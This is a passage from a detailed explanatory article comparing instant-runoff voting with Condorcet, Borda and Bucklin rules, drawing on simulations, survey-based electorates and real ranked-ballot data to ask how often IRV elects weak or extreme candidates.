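| Coombs | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

IRV was much better than plurality at avoiding the farthest candidate but only a little better at electing the nearest one. Its winner was almost equally likely to be any of the three closest candidates. In these simulations, IRV was close to the Condorcet rules in how rarely it elected the farthest candidate, but closer to plurality in how often it elected the nearest.

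The 5 percent rate is well above McCune and Wilson's 0.11 percent for minimum-utility winners with one cluster in a plane, even though they expect worst-candidate wins to become much rarer with four or more candidates. It probably results from close contests between the outer candidates, which chance imbalances among 1,000 voters can decide. Such contests are more common when the candidates are close together.

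Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit returned to Merrill's question in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024), estimating the average utility of winners in electorates with various numbers of dimensions. McCune and Wilson based their own models on that work. Holliday cites it in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) to support the view that Condorcet rules elect candidates who represent the electorate well. He also advocates a Condorcet rule for four-candidate elections like Alaska's.

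Other recent simulations disagree about how much the choice of rule matters. Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, simulated individual voters for the research organization Mathematica. Plurality and IRV ranked at the bottom on every metric they analyzed, and a large gap separated Condorcet rules from all others. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 rules on electorates from spatial models, random rankings and surveys, and found that most had very similar utility efficiency. These results are partly compatible, since a rule can rank near the bottom even when most scores are close. But Zhang and colleagues call the gap "stark", so the choice of electorates and metrics must matter too.

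### How much depends on the assumptions

The bullet-vote results depend heavily on the assumption that voters leave out candidates at random. In the worked example, the right's voters drop their second choice as often as the left's do, although A and C are only 0.3 units apart and the left's second choice is 2 units from B. If voters instead rank only candidates within 1.5 units of them, about 36 percent cast bullet votes, nearly the same rate as in the random case, but almost all of them are B's supporters. C's voters all rank a second choice, and A again beats B by 505 to 495. C is still the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast.

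The same number of bullet votes can either elect the minimum-utility candidate or leave the result unchanged, depending on who casts them. McCune and Wilson chose random truncation for its simplicity and mention distance cutoffs as a sensible alternative. The rates of 9.8 and 21.2 percent therefore describe electorates in which many voters don't rank a close ally of their favorite. That may happen when allied candidates have campaigned bitterly against each other or when voters know little about the second candidate, but there is no reason to expect it everywhere.

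Merrill's results show that the spread of the candidates also matters. McCune and Wilson always draw candidates from the same distribution as the voters, which favors IRV in a one-cluster electorate. If candidates moved toward the middle instead, there would be more center squeezes. However, candidates choose their positions partly in response to the voting rule. Merrill's 1984 simulations suggest that under IRV, as under plurality, candidates who want to win would not all converge on the median voter. If so, the crowded center that makes IRV perform badly may be less common under IRV than under a Condorcet rule, and comparisons that give every rule the same candidates miss this effect. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) finds that Condorcet rules' advantage in electing moderates shrinks considerably in more realistic electorates built from survey data.

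Another assumption is that a voter's utility falls in direct proportion to distance. This hardly matters in a symmetric electorate with one cluster, where the candidate farthest from the center is the worst as long as voters prefer closer candidates. It matters a great deal in a polarized electorate. If half the voters are at −1 and half at 1, a candidate at the center and one at 1 give voters the same average utility under this assumption, but the central candidate is better if each additional unit of distance lowers utility more than the last, and worse if it lowers utility less.

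| How a voter's loss grows with distance | Average loss, candidate at 0 | Average loss, candidate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root | 1 | 0.71 |
| In proportion | 1 | 1 |
| As the square | 1 | 2 |

If losses grow in proportion to distance, the two candidates are equally good. If losses grow with the square of distance, meaning voters are especially averse to candidates far from them, the centrist is much better. If they grow with its square root, meaning voters see little difference between two distant candidates, the centrist is worse, and eliminating that candidate would increase social utility. The harm from a center squeeze in a polarized electorate therefore depends on how losses grow with distance, which can't be determined from the ballots or the positions. McCune and Wilson suggest testing their results with other measures of utility.

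Distance may not be the right basis for utility. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* notes a vigorous debate over whether voters respond to distance or to direction. In directional theories, voters prefer candidates who take their side of an issue strongly, so a group's favorite candidate could be more extreme than the group itself.

McCune and Wilson also assume that voters are always sincere. In the worked example with complete ballots, B's supporters get A, their last choice. If 18 of these 477 voters had ranked C first, A would have had the fewest first places and C would have beaten B by 541 to 459. Such strategic voting would prevent some of the Borda-loser wins in the table, but the voters would need to know in advance that B would lose and that C was slightly behind A. Green-Armytage and colleagues found that IRV and a Condorcet-IRV hybrid were the rules most resistant to strategy, apart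 from letting one voter decide. Sincere voting is therefore a more reasonable assumption for IRV than for most rules, and the simulations may overstate the performance of IRV's competitors more than that of IRV.

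## Simulations built on surveys of American voters

The simulations described so far modeled electorates as bell curves or combinations of bell curves. Two groups of researchers have instead built electorates from the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey in which more than 50,000 Americans answer questions about their politics. The groups disagree about how much more extreme the winners are under IRV than under Condorcet rules.

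Both studies judge a winner by distance from the median voter, who has half the electorate on each side. When voters are placed on a line, the median position minimizes the total distance to them, so a winner close to it usually has high social utility too. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) defend the ideal behind this measure as a "compromise principle", the idea that a middle course is better than victory for either of two opposing sides.

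This measure shows how moderate a winner is for their state. In one simulated Wyoming, the median voter is at 0.29 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, among people who call themselves conservative. The winner's distance from the median voter doesn't show whether they were the weakest candidate, since all the candidates may be close to the median or all far from it.

### The case against IRV in polarized states

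In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (2024), Atkinson, Foley and Ganz asked what would happen if every state adopted IRV. They placed voters on a left-right line by party attachment. They put strong Democrats in the leftmost fifth, other Democrats and people who leaned Democratic in the next fifth, and people attached to neither party in the middle. Republicans went in the matching positions on the right. In most states this produced large groups at both ends and few people in between.

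Each state had 100,000 simulated voters. The researchers ran at least 100,000 elections per state, each with four candidates drawn at random from these voters, because Alaska's general elections have four. Every voter knew where the candidates stood and ranked them from nearest to farthest. Foley reported on Election Law Blog that Condorcet winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV winners in every state, and that the difference was much larger in states with two polarized camps.

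Atkinson and colleagues concluded that reformers worried about polarization should choose another way of counting ranked ballots, because IRV performs worst relative to the alternatives in the states where its advocates hope it will help. According to New America's *Can ranking candidates fix elections?* (2024), the article helped change the mind of Lee Drutman, a political scientist who had written a book calling for ranked-choice voting.

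The median voter theorem already guaranteed the direction of the result, since IRV can at best match a rule that always elects the candidate nearest the median. The simulations estimate how far IRV falls short of that rule, and the estimate depends on the assumed electorate and on the assumption that every voter ranks all the candidates.

### Why polarization hurts a median candidate

*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) analyzes a simpler race between a candidate drawn from the left half of the electorate, one drawn from the right half and one exactly at the median. The median candidate is the Condorcet winner and so wins under IRV unless eliminated in the first round. If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a short calculation shows that the median candidate survives that round in a third of elections.

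Voters becoming more extreme can help or hurt the median candidate. Anyone beyond 1/2 is closer to the candidate on their own side than to the median candidate. If some of these voters move even farther out, their first choices stay the same, but the candidates drawn from among them become more extreme and lose voters nearer the center, which helps the median candidate. If voters near the center move out past 1/2 instead, the median candidate loses potential supporters. Atkinson and Ganz prove that when both halves of the electorate move apart as a whole, the losses outweigh the gains, and the average winner is farther from the median.

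A moderate can't always avoid elimination by taking a different position. If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the rivals are at −0.4 and 0.5, a moderate anywhere between them gets 22.5 percent of first-choice votes, while the rivals get at least 30 and 25 percent.

Atkinson and Ganz accept that IRV does at least as well as plurality when the same three candidates run. But they argue that plurality elections usually come down to two serious candidates, so the fair comparison is between a two-candidate plurality race and an IRV race that adds a moderate. In their model, IRV has a clear advantage over plurality when polarization is low but none when it is extreme.

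### Adding partial ballots, abstention and mistakes

In March 2026, David McCune and seven colleagues reran the survey simulations under different assumptions in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. They questioned using party attachment to place voters. Someone on the far left may feel little loyalty to a Democratic Party that seems too conservative, and someone attached to neither party may be a libertarian rather than a centrist. They instead used how people described their own ideology, on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, and created 100,001 voters per state.

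Few people called themselves somewhat liberal or somewhat conservative, so most states had three camps, with one in the middle. McCune and colleagues also made a two-camp version to keep the polarized setting of the earlier work. In this version, middle-of-the-road voters who favored a party joined the liberals or the conservatives.

The choice between two and three camps matters a great deal even with complete ballots. In Alaska's two-camp version with four candidates, IRV winners were on average 36 percent farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners were (0.132 versus 0.097). In the three-camp version, they were 12 percent farther (0.064 versus 0.057).

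McCune and colleagues then compared six models of how people vote:

- In the ideal model, as in the earlier study, everyone votes, knows the candidates' positions and ranks them all.
- With a distance cutoff, voters leave out candidates who are too far away.
- With random truncation, voters leave out candidates by chance.
- With abstention, people vote only if a candidate is within 0.14 of them, which is about one step on the ideological scale.
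- With uncertainty, each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14.
- The "most realistic" model combines the distance cutoff, abstention and uncertainty, though the researchers say they don't know that it is more realistic than the others.

The table shows each winner's average distance from the median voter across all states in four-candidate, two-camp elections. The gap is how much farther away the IRV winner is, as a percentage of the Condorcet winner's distance.

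| Model | Condorcet | IRV | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Uncertainty | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Distance cutoff | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Uncertainty changes about 55 percent of the ballots but hardly affects the averages. Partial ballots have the largest effect. They close the gap between Condorcet winners and IRV winners by making Condorcet winners more extreme, while IRV winners stay about where they were.

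In these averages, the Condorcet rule is more sensitive to partial ballots than IRV is. Atkinson said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *‘Spoiler’ Alert* (2024) that under IRV, unlike other systems, "a small change in voter behavior can have a big impact", which may be true of close elections in which a few votes decide who is eliminated.

The results for individual states vary widely.

| Four candidates, two camps | Ideal | Distance cutoff | Most realistic |
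|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, Condorcet | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| Alaska, IRV | 0.132 | 0.139 | 0.163 |
| Alaska, gap | 36% | 9% | 23% |
| Michigan, Condorcet | 0.134 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Michigan, IRV | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.258 |
| Michigan, gap | 41% | 0% | 8% |

McCune and colleagues give Michigan's ideal gap as 41 percent in one passage and 32.2 percent in another, but only 41 percent matches their tables. The fall from 41 percent to 8 percent is about four-fifths, slightly more than the three-quarters they report. In Alaska, whose elections prompted the original study, almost two-thirds of the gap remains in the most realistic model.

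The percentages can make small distances seem large. Michigan's ideal gap of 0.055 is about two-fifths of one step on the seven-step scale. The two rules can also elect different candidates even when their average distances are similar. In Michigan's three-camp version of the most realistic model, the winners differ in about 35 percent of four-candidate elections, although the average distance is 0.116 for IRV and 0.122 for the Condorcet rule. IRV elects more candidates who are somewhat liberal or middle-of-the-road, and the Condorcet rule elects more who are somewhat conservative.

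### How a centrist loses second choices

An example shows why partial ballots affect the two rules so differently. Candidate L is at −0.35, M at 0 and R at 0.35. Voters leave any candidate more than 0.37 away from them off their ballots, which is the cutoff that McCune and colleagues use for three candidates.

| Voters | Position | Complete ballot | Ballot with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.40 | L-M-R | L |
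| 26 | −0.30 | L-M-R | L-M |
| 9 | −0.05 | M-L-R | M-L |
| 8 | 0.05 | M-R-L | M-R |
| 22 | 0.30 | R-M-L | R-M |
| 17 | 0.40 | R-M-L | R |

With complete ballots, M beats L by 56 to 44 and R by 61 to 39, so a Condorcet rule elects M. IRV eliminates M, who has only 17 first-place rankings, and L then beats R by 53 to 47.

With the cutoff, 35 voters cast bullet votes. The 17 voters at 0.40 no longer count for M against L, so L wins that contest by 44 to 39. L also still beats R by 53 to 47, so L is now the Condorcet winner, and both rules elect L. The IRV count does not change, because L and R both reach the final round and their supporters' second choices are never counted.

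M's head-to-head victory over L depended on R's supporters, many of whom are too far from M to rank anyone but R. Those 17 voters are still closer to M than to L, so by not ranking M they help elect L, their last choice. A centrist is especially likely to lose second choices this way in a polarized electorate, where most voters are far from the center.

### When Borda and Bucklin elect more moderate winners

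Bucklin voting would still elect M in the example. The cutoff removes 35 of M's second places, but M keeps 65 first and second places combined, against 53 for L and 47 for R. Pessimistic Borda, the version that McCune and colleagues use, would elect L with 97 points, against 86 for R and 82 for M.

In the most realistic model with four candidates and two camps, the average winner is 0.163 from the median under Bucklin, 0.166 under Borda and 0.203 under plurality. The average winner under the Condorcet rule or IRV is farther from the median than under Bucklin or Borda. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, Bucklin's winners are the closest in 29 states, Borda's in 21, IRV's in one (Vermont) and the Condorcet rule's in none.

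Bucklin's advantage is more consistent than Borda's in these polarized electorates. With the distance cutoff alone, Bucklin averages 0.137, still better than the Condorcet rule, but Borda averages 0.157, worse than IRV. In the most realistic model's three-camp version, Borda, Bucklin and the Condorcet rule are nearly equal, at 0.130, 0.134 and 0.133.

These comparisons assume that voters would fill out the same ballots under every rule. That is hard to believe for Bucklin, because few voters marked a second choice in Alabama's Bucklin primaries. If equally few simulated voters marked one, Bucklin would often elect the plurality winner.

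### Which voters leave candidates out

McCune and colleagues chose distance cutoffs of 0.37 with three candidates and 0.26 with four to produce roughly the median bullet-vote rates in competitive American ranked-choice elections, 35 and 34 percent. Those rates come from research on about 4,000 real elections, described in the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*. The cutoffs therefore roughly match the real share of bullet voters, but don't necessarily identify the people who would cast bullet votes.

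If ballots are truncated at random, with a similar number of bullet votes, the gap is 18 percent instead of 3. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that a voter at −0.5 might not stop after ranking a candidate at −0.4. If the other candidates are at 0.2 and 0.4, this voter may dislike the one at 0.4 enough to rank the one at 0.2 second, and a centrist depends on such voters.

Some centrists could still win head-to-head contests if many voters cast bullet votes, which rank only one candidate. *Robust Electoral Competition*, by Atkinson and Ganz, gives an example in which 35 percent of voters are liberals, 40 percent are conservatives and 25 percent are moderates who rank the median candidate first. IRV eliminates that candidate. If 35 percent of each group cast bullet votes, the median candidate would still beat the left candidate by 51 to 35 and the right candidate by about 48 to 40. The median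 candidate would lose to the right candidate only if liberals making up more than 20 percent of all voters left the median candidate unranked, and to the left candidate only if conservatives making up more than 30 percent of all voters did so.

Whether the gap nearly disappears also depends on the number of candidates. With three rather than four, the distance cutoff reduces the average gap in the two-camp version only from 16 to 10 percent, and the most realistic model also leaves it at 10 percent. In Michigan, the most realistic model increases the three-candidate gap from 16 to 19 percent. The four-candidate cutoff is stricter, and in Michigan it produces a median bullet-vote rate of 40 percent, above the target of 34.

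The original estimate of the Condorcet rule's advantage is probably too high, because real voters leave some candidates off their ballots. But the evidence that the advantage almost disappears comes mainly from four-candidate elections in which distant voters are the ones who stop ranking. Nobody knows how common that pattern is, and McCune and colleagues say they know of no thorough study of why voters cast short ballots.

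### Whether voters would rank differently under another rule

If a Condorcet rule led voters to rank every candidate, the original simulations would be more realistic than the newer ones. McCune and colleagues doubt that it would have this effect, because many voters leave candidates out under IRV even though they have no real incentive to do so.

They suspect that a Condorcet rule might even lead to more bullet votes, because candidates to the left and right of a popular centrist could ask supporters not to rank the centrist. They calculate that in Alaska's 2022 special House election, about 8,500 more bullet votes from supporters of the Republican Sarah Palin would have made the Democrat Mary Peltola the Condorcet winner instead of Nick Begich, a more moderate Republican. They note that this would not have helped Palin, so her supporters would have had good reason to ignore such a request.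 Palin did ask for bullet votes in that election, and 36 percent of her supporters cast them.

In *Reform for Realists*, Parsons and Hutchinson (2025) warn against comparing an established reform's actual record with an untested reform's hypothetical performance. They suggest studying Condorcet rules in private organizations and then in cities before considering them for state or federal elections. Their warning applies to both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. McCune and colleagues also say they would like to see a jurisdiction try a Condorcet rule.

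Both sets of simulations also draw candidates at random from the voters, so they can't test Atkinson and Ganz's main argument for Condorcet voting, which is about incentives. If a centrist can enter the race and win whenever both major parties ignore the middle, the parties have a reason not to ignore it. With complete ballots and a candidate always at the median, the Condorcet winner's distance from the median would be zero. Partial ballots would weaken the parties' incentive, because they make a centrist less likely to win.

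Atkinson, Foley and Ganz don't appear to have published a reply to the newer simulations. Since the 2024 article, Foley has applied their argument to the 2026 Senate race in Texas in *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race*. Foley argued that a majority preferred Senator John Cornyn to both his Republican rival Ken Paxton and the Democrat, but that IRV would eliminate Cornyn for having the fewest first choices. A Condorcet rule would elect Cornyn only if enough Democrats ranked a Republican senator second and enough Paxton supporters ranked Cornyn at all.

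## How often it happens in real ranked ballots

McCune and Wilson examined ballots from 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections. On the ballots as voters cast them, IRV elected a Borda or Bucklin loser in only a handful of the Australian and American contests. The rates rise when the researchers fill in the missing rankings, and rise again if contests in which a candidate won a majority of first-choice votes are excluded.

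### The three sets of elections

The Australian elections filled single offices, mostly in local government in New South Wales. Most of the American ones were municipal, in cities such as Minneapolis, Oakland and New York, but the set also includes federal elections in Alaska and Maine and 27 internal elections of the American Psychological Association.

Few of these contests had exactly three candidates: 133 in the United States, 6 in Australia and 3 in Scotland. For the rest, McCune and Wilson ran the IRV count until three candidates remained and then treated the election as a three-candidate race. This doesn't change the IRV winner, but it creates extra bullet votes, because a voter who ranked four candidates may have ranked only one of the last three. It can also count an election as a weak candidate's win even though IRV did not elect the weakest candidate in the race, because the weakest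 of the last three may still be stronger than everyone eliminated earlier.

The Scottish elections chose local councillors, usually three or four at a time, by the single transferable vote. McCune and Wilson therefore had to work out who would have won if the same ballots had filled one seat under IRV, and most of the Scottish winners in their tables are hypothetical. Parties and voters also act differently when there are several seats. A large party often runs two or more candidates, and its supporters split their first-place votes among them. If two of the last three candidates belong to one party, its supporters have an obvious reason to rank the outsider last. This resembles the polarized simulations in which two candidates stood in one camp and one in the other.

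To make the Scottish ballots look more like those from a single-seat race, the researchers also analyzed a version with one candidate per party. They kept each party's candidate with the highest Borda score and deleted the others from every ballot. Wellesley College's website *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, which has results from the same ballots, lists seven other ways to do this, such as keeping the candidate with the most first places or whichever of a party's candidates each voter ranked highest. McCune and Wilson's choice may make weak winners look a little rarer than they would be, because it removes each party's candidates with lower Borda scores.

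### Results on the ballots as cast

The table shows how many IRV winners were the weakest of the last three candidates.

| Winner is the | Australia (325) | Scotland (1,128) | Scotland, one per party (1,128) | United States (401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-Borda loser | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Optimistic-Borda loser | 2 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| Pessimistic-Borda loser | 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Bucklin loser | 0 | 26 | 16 | 2 |

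The four American entries come from only two elections, one of which was for more than one seat. The other, a Minneapolis city council race with no Condorcet winner, is the only American single-seat example of IRV electing the weakest candidate by any of these measures. Its winner was both the Bucklin loser and the pessimistic-Borda loser, but one of the other two candidates was the average-Borda loser and the third was the optimistic-Borda loser, so each of the three was weakest by at least one measure.

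The two Australian cases are not much stronger evidence against IRV. Both winners came last only under optimistic Borda, which tends to penalize candidates with many bullet votes, and one was the Condorcet winner.

In Scotland, optimistic Borda produces 57 cases, or 5.05 percent, but the number falls to 13 with one candidate per party. Most of the original cases therefore seem to depend on parties running several candidates. The same effect can't occur in a mayoral race where each party or faction has one candidate, but it could where two members of the same party face an opponent.

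### Filling in the missing rankings

The simulations with complete ballots are hard to compare with real elections, in which many voters rank only one candidate. McCune and Wilson therefore also completed these "bullet votes" in proportion to the second choices of voters with the same first choice. If 30 voters rank A-B-C and 20 rank A-C-B, 100 bullet votes for A become 60 A-B-C ballots and 40 A-C-B ballots.

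| Winner, on completed ballots, is the | Australia | Scotland | Scotland, one per party | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda loser | 1 (0.31%) | 17 (1.51%) | 16 (1.42%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| Bucklin loser | 11 (3.38%) | 62 (5.50%) | 37 (3.28%) | 9 (2.24%) |
| Candidate with the most last places | 19 (5.85%) | 101 (8.95%) | 38 (3.37%) | 11 (2.74%) |

The number of Bucklin losers rises from 0 to 11 in Australia and from 2 to 9 in the United States. An invented election with 100 voters shows how this can happen.

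| Ballot | As cast | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 20 | – |
| A-B-C | 9 | 18 |
| A-C-B | 11 | 22 |
| B only | 15 | – |
| B-A-C | 2 | 4 |
| B-C-A | 14 | 27 |
| C only | 14 | – |
| C-A-B | 7 | 14 |
| C-B-A | 8 | 15 |

A has 40 first-place votes, B has 31 and C has 29. IRV eliminates C and elects A, who beats B by 47 to 39 on the ballots as cast and by 54 to 46 on the completed ballots. On the ballots as cast, first and second places together total 49 for A, 48 for B and 54 for C, so B is the Bucklin loser. On the completed ballots, they total 58 for A, 64 for B and 78 for C, so A is the Bucklin loser.

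Completion adds only second places, and A can't gain any from ballots that already rank A first. Before completion, 49 of the 100 voters gave nobody a second place, so first places made up most of each candidate's total. An IRV winner never has the fewest first places, which makes the winner less likely to come last under Bucklin when many voters cast bullet votes. This effect weakens as voters give more second places.

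Completion can also change who wins. In the earlier center squeeze example, where W was last on three measures, F would have won the final round by about 48 to 43 if 35 percent of each group had cast bullet votes. Completing the ballots restores the lost transfers, and W wins 51 to 49.

Whether the completed figures are more accurate depends on why voters stopped after one name. If they had no opinion about the other candidates, completion invents preferences. But some voters stop because a party tells them to. According to FairVote's summary, *Ranked choice voting in Australia and America* found that the share of Australian Labor voters who ranked a single candidate reached 72 percent in elections where Labor's campaign material recommended it, and fell sharply when the material recommended ranking more. Many of those voters presumably had a second choice, so in Australia completion may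 recover real preferences. It still assumes that bullet voters would split the same way as voters who ranked more candidates. Where nearly everyone casts a bullet vote, completion assigns the preferences of a few unusual voters to everyone else.

### Last places, majorities and Condorcet winners

With complete ballots, a winner with the most last places is also the Bucklin loser unless a majority of voters ranked that winner first. In Australia, 19 winners had the most last places and 11 of them were also Bucklin losers, so the other 8 had a majority of first places. In the United States, 2 of the 11 winners with the most last places had such a majority. Any rule that always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first would also have elected these 10 winners.

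These were majorities among the last three candidates, and some of the winners probably lacked one when the count began. By the same subtraction, 39 Scottish winners had both a majority among the last three and the most last places, but Wellesley College counts only 13 Scottish elections in which the winner had a majority from the start. With one candidate per party, the 39 cases fall to one, probably because many of the 39 winners faced two candidates from a single rival party, whose supporters ranked the winner last.

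Even the Bucklin losers are a mixed group, because a Bucklin loser can be a strong candidate.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | A | B | C |
| 24 | A | C | B |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 24 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 22 | C | B | A |

A beats both rivals by 51 to 49 and has the highest Borda score, with 102 against 100 for B and 98 for C. But A has only 54 first and second places, while B and C have 73 each. 48 voters rank A first and 46 rank A last. Those 46 hurt A badly under Bucklin because each of them gives a point to both B and C. A is the best choice by most standards, but people who think a candidate should be acceptable to as many voters as possible may object.

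This helps to explain why, on the completed American ballots, nine IRV winners are Bucklin losers and only one is a Borda loser. At least eight of those nine had a higher Borda score than at least one rival. The Borda figure better shows how often IRV elects somebody with weak support overall, and the Bucklin figure better shows how often it elects somebody divisive.

Divisive winners are not clearly rarer in real elections than in random ones. In Australia, 5.85 percent of winners had the most last places on completed ballots, close to the 6.38 percent under anonymous culture. Gehrlein and Lepelley argued that paradoxes that are rare in random models should be even rarer in practice, and McCune and Wilson agree that IRV's other failures usually follow this pattern. The Borda rates also fit it, since they are lower in real elections than in either random model.

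### Leaving out the lopsided contests

All these percentages include elections in which one candidate won a majority of first-place votes. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) analyzed 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023 and found that 228 had such a winner. Some of those had only two candidates, so the share would be lower among races with three or more. A majority winner can't be the Bucklin loser or the average-Borda loser, so including these elections can only lower the percentages.

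Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) provide a fairer denominator in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. They collected 182 American single-office elections in which no candidate won a first-round majority. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of them and failed to elect an existing Condorcet winner in two. The remaining election had no Condorcet winner. Because a Condorcet winner is never the average-Borda loser, only the last three elections could have elected an average-Borda loser, and their ballots show that none did.

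IRV therefore appears to have elected the average-Borda loser in none of 182 competitive American elections, compared with 4.1 percent of elections without a majority winner under the anonymous culture model. If the true rate were 4.1 percent, the probability of finding no cases in 182 elections would be about 1 in 2,000.

The results for Bucklin losers are less favorable. If about half of McCune and Wilson's 401 American elections had a majority winner, the nine cases on completed ballots would make up about 4.5 percent of the rest, which is twice the published rate but still well below the 11.4 percent under anonymous culture.

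Even among the 182 elections, the third candidate was often far behind, while IRV's critics are mainly concerned with races that any of three candidates could win. There doesn't seem to be a published rate, based on real ballots, for how often IRV misses the Condorcet winner in such races. Sightline, a think tank that defends IRV, mentions a study cited by supporters of a rival method, which says this could happen in about 20 percent of elections where the vote splits nearly into thirds. That figure is second-hand and comes without a count of real elections, so it deserves little weight.

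*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that closeness matters. It compares IRV with the Baldwin rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. The two rules chose different winners in 25 of 430 elections, and all but a few of these were among the elections with the smallest gap between the top two Borda scores. The IRV winner and the Borda winner differed in 16 percent of 69 elections in trade unions and similar organizations, which tended to have fewer voters, compared with 5 percent of political elections.

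So the chance of a weak winner in a real three-way race is higher than any of the published percentages suggest, but there are too few cases to say how much higher. Even the rate at which IRV misses Condorcet winners is uncertain. In the 182 elections, it missed two of 181 Condorcet winners, or 1.1 percent, but if we treat these elections as a random sample, the data fit a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 percent.

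### The wider record on Condorcet winners

Researchers have studied IRV's record of electing Condorcet winners much more than its record of electing weak candidates.

| Study | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | IRV missed the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 American, no first-round majority | 181 | 2 |
| Calia and colleagues | 521, mostly American | 516 | about 8 |
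| Todd and Volić | 538 American | 536 | at least 2 |

The last row comes from *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), which proposes a Condorcet rule modeled on Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Todd and Volić tested the rule on 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 from the American Psychological Association. They discuss two elections in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, one in Burlington, Vermont, and one in Alaska, but they don't say these were the only ones.

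Calia and colleagues find more misses than the other two studies, though their rate is still small, at 1.6 percent. Their collection is broader, with some elections from Ireland, Scotland and Britain's Labour Party as well as the union elections. Researchers also handle partial ballots in different ways, which can decide a close head-to-head contest.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they largely count the same ballots. All three used a public collection that FairVote assembled, as did two other studies, one by Fox and Bruyns and one by McCune and Wilson. FairVote supports IRV, but there is no sign that this affected the records, which come from election offices. Two or three elections also account for most of the known American failures.

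Todd and Volić also tested their rule on ballots from other countries. All 328 Australian elections in a set from Nicholas Stephanopoulos had a Condorcet winner, as did 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. But McCune and Wilson mention a 2021 Australian mayoral race in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner.

Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a Condorcet winner in only 74 percent. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, so ties and cycles must be far more common in such polls than in a city election with thousands of voters and a few serious candidates. IRV's good record is partly due to the kind of elections governments use it for.

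The Borda count does worse on the same kind of ballots. Fox and Bruyns tested five versions of it, which differ in how they score unranked candidates and in how many extra points they give for high rankings. These versions failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2.6 to 5.5 percent of the 419 elections that had one. Average Borda failed to do so in 3.1 percent, and in one election it would have defeated a candidate with a majority of first-place votes.

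Fox and Bruyns compare these Borda figures with Graham-Squire and McCune's 1.1 percent for IRV, but warn that the data are different. The difference makes IRV look worse by comparison, because the 1.1 percent excludes elections with majority winners and the Borda figures include them. If the same two elections are IRV's only misses among the 419, its rate for those 419 is about 0.5 percent. A low Borda score on partial ballots doesn't prove that a candidate is weak, though Borda scores may still help identify weak candidates.

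### Elections with four or more candidates

McCune and Wilson expect weak winners to be rarer in larger fields but leave measuring this to future work. In the fullest study of such elections, researchers from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy examined about 4,000 real elections in 2024 and 2025, roughly half of them political. They concluded that IRV and Condorcet rules agree in an overwhelming majority of elections and are unlikely to elect "weak" or "fringe" candidates.

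The researchers call a winner "fringe" if the winner's Borda score is below some percentage of the highest score, and they try nine percentages. This measures how far the winner is behind the top scorer. It is more informative than checking whether the winner came last, because in a field of seven with two or three hopeless candidates, a poor winner could easily finish fourth or fifth. A's score is 70 percent of B's in the 19-voter example, and W's is 46 percent of E's in the four-candidate center squeeze.

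One weakness of the measure is that it relies on Borda scores, which depend heavily on how unranked candidates are treated when there are many of them. The choice of percentage is also arbitrary, which the researchers acknowledge by testing nine different values.

Condorcet rules looked slightly better than IRV in the Institute's simulations. The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* reports that Condorcet rules were the best at avoiding fringe winners, because they avoid the center squeeze. The Institute nevertheless thinks that the choice between the two makes little practical difference and that IRV has logistical and pragmatic advantages. That view is fair given how often the winners differ, but it is less informative about the stakes when they do. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that a single failure in an important election could outweigh a good overall record.

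McCune and Wilson's ballots come from this project, so their results and the Institute's are based on largely the same elections. There is also little evidence from the most recent elections. Todd and Volić's American ballots end in 2024, so they leave out New York City's 2025 mayoral primary and everything from 2026.

### What the ballots leave out

Ballots don't show social utility, so nobody knows how often IRV elects the minimum-utility candidate in real elections. This is a serious gap because that measure had the highest rate in the simulations, 21.2 percent.

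Many voters also leave their rankings incomplete. Calia and colleagues found that 41.8 percent of voters in 430 elections ranked only one candidate and 26.4 percent filled in the whole ballot. They point out that this helps explain why different voting rules so often elect the same candidate. If every voter ranked only one candidate, the rules would always elect the same candidate, and no study of the ballots could find a failure.

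Some of these voters couldn't have ranked every candidate, because the ballot didn't have enough room in 72 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections. Minneapolis, for example, allows three rankings no matter how many people run. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, Dickerson, Martin and McCune use 1,171 real elections to study how such limits can change the winner.

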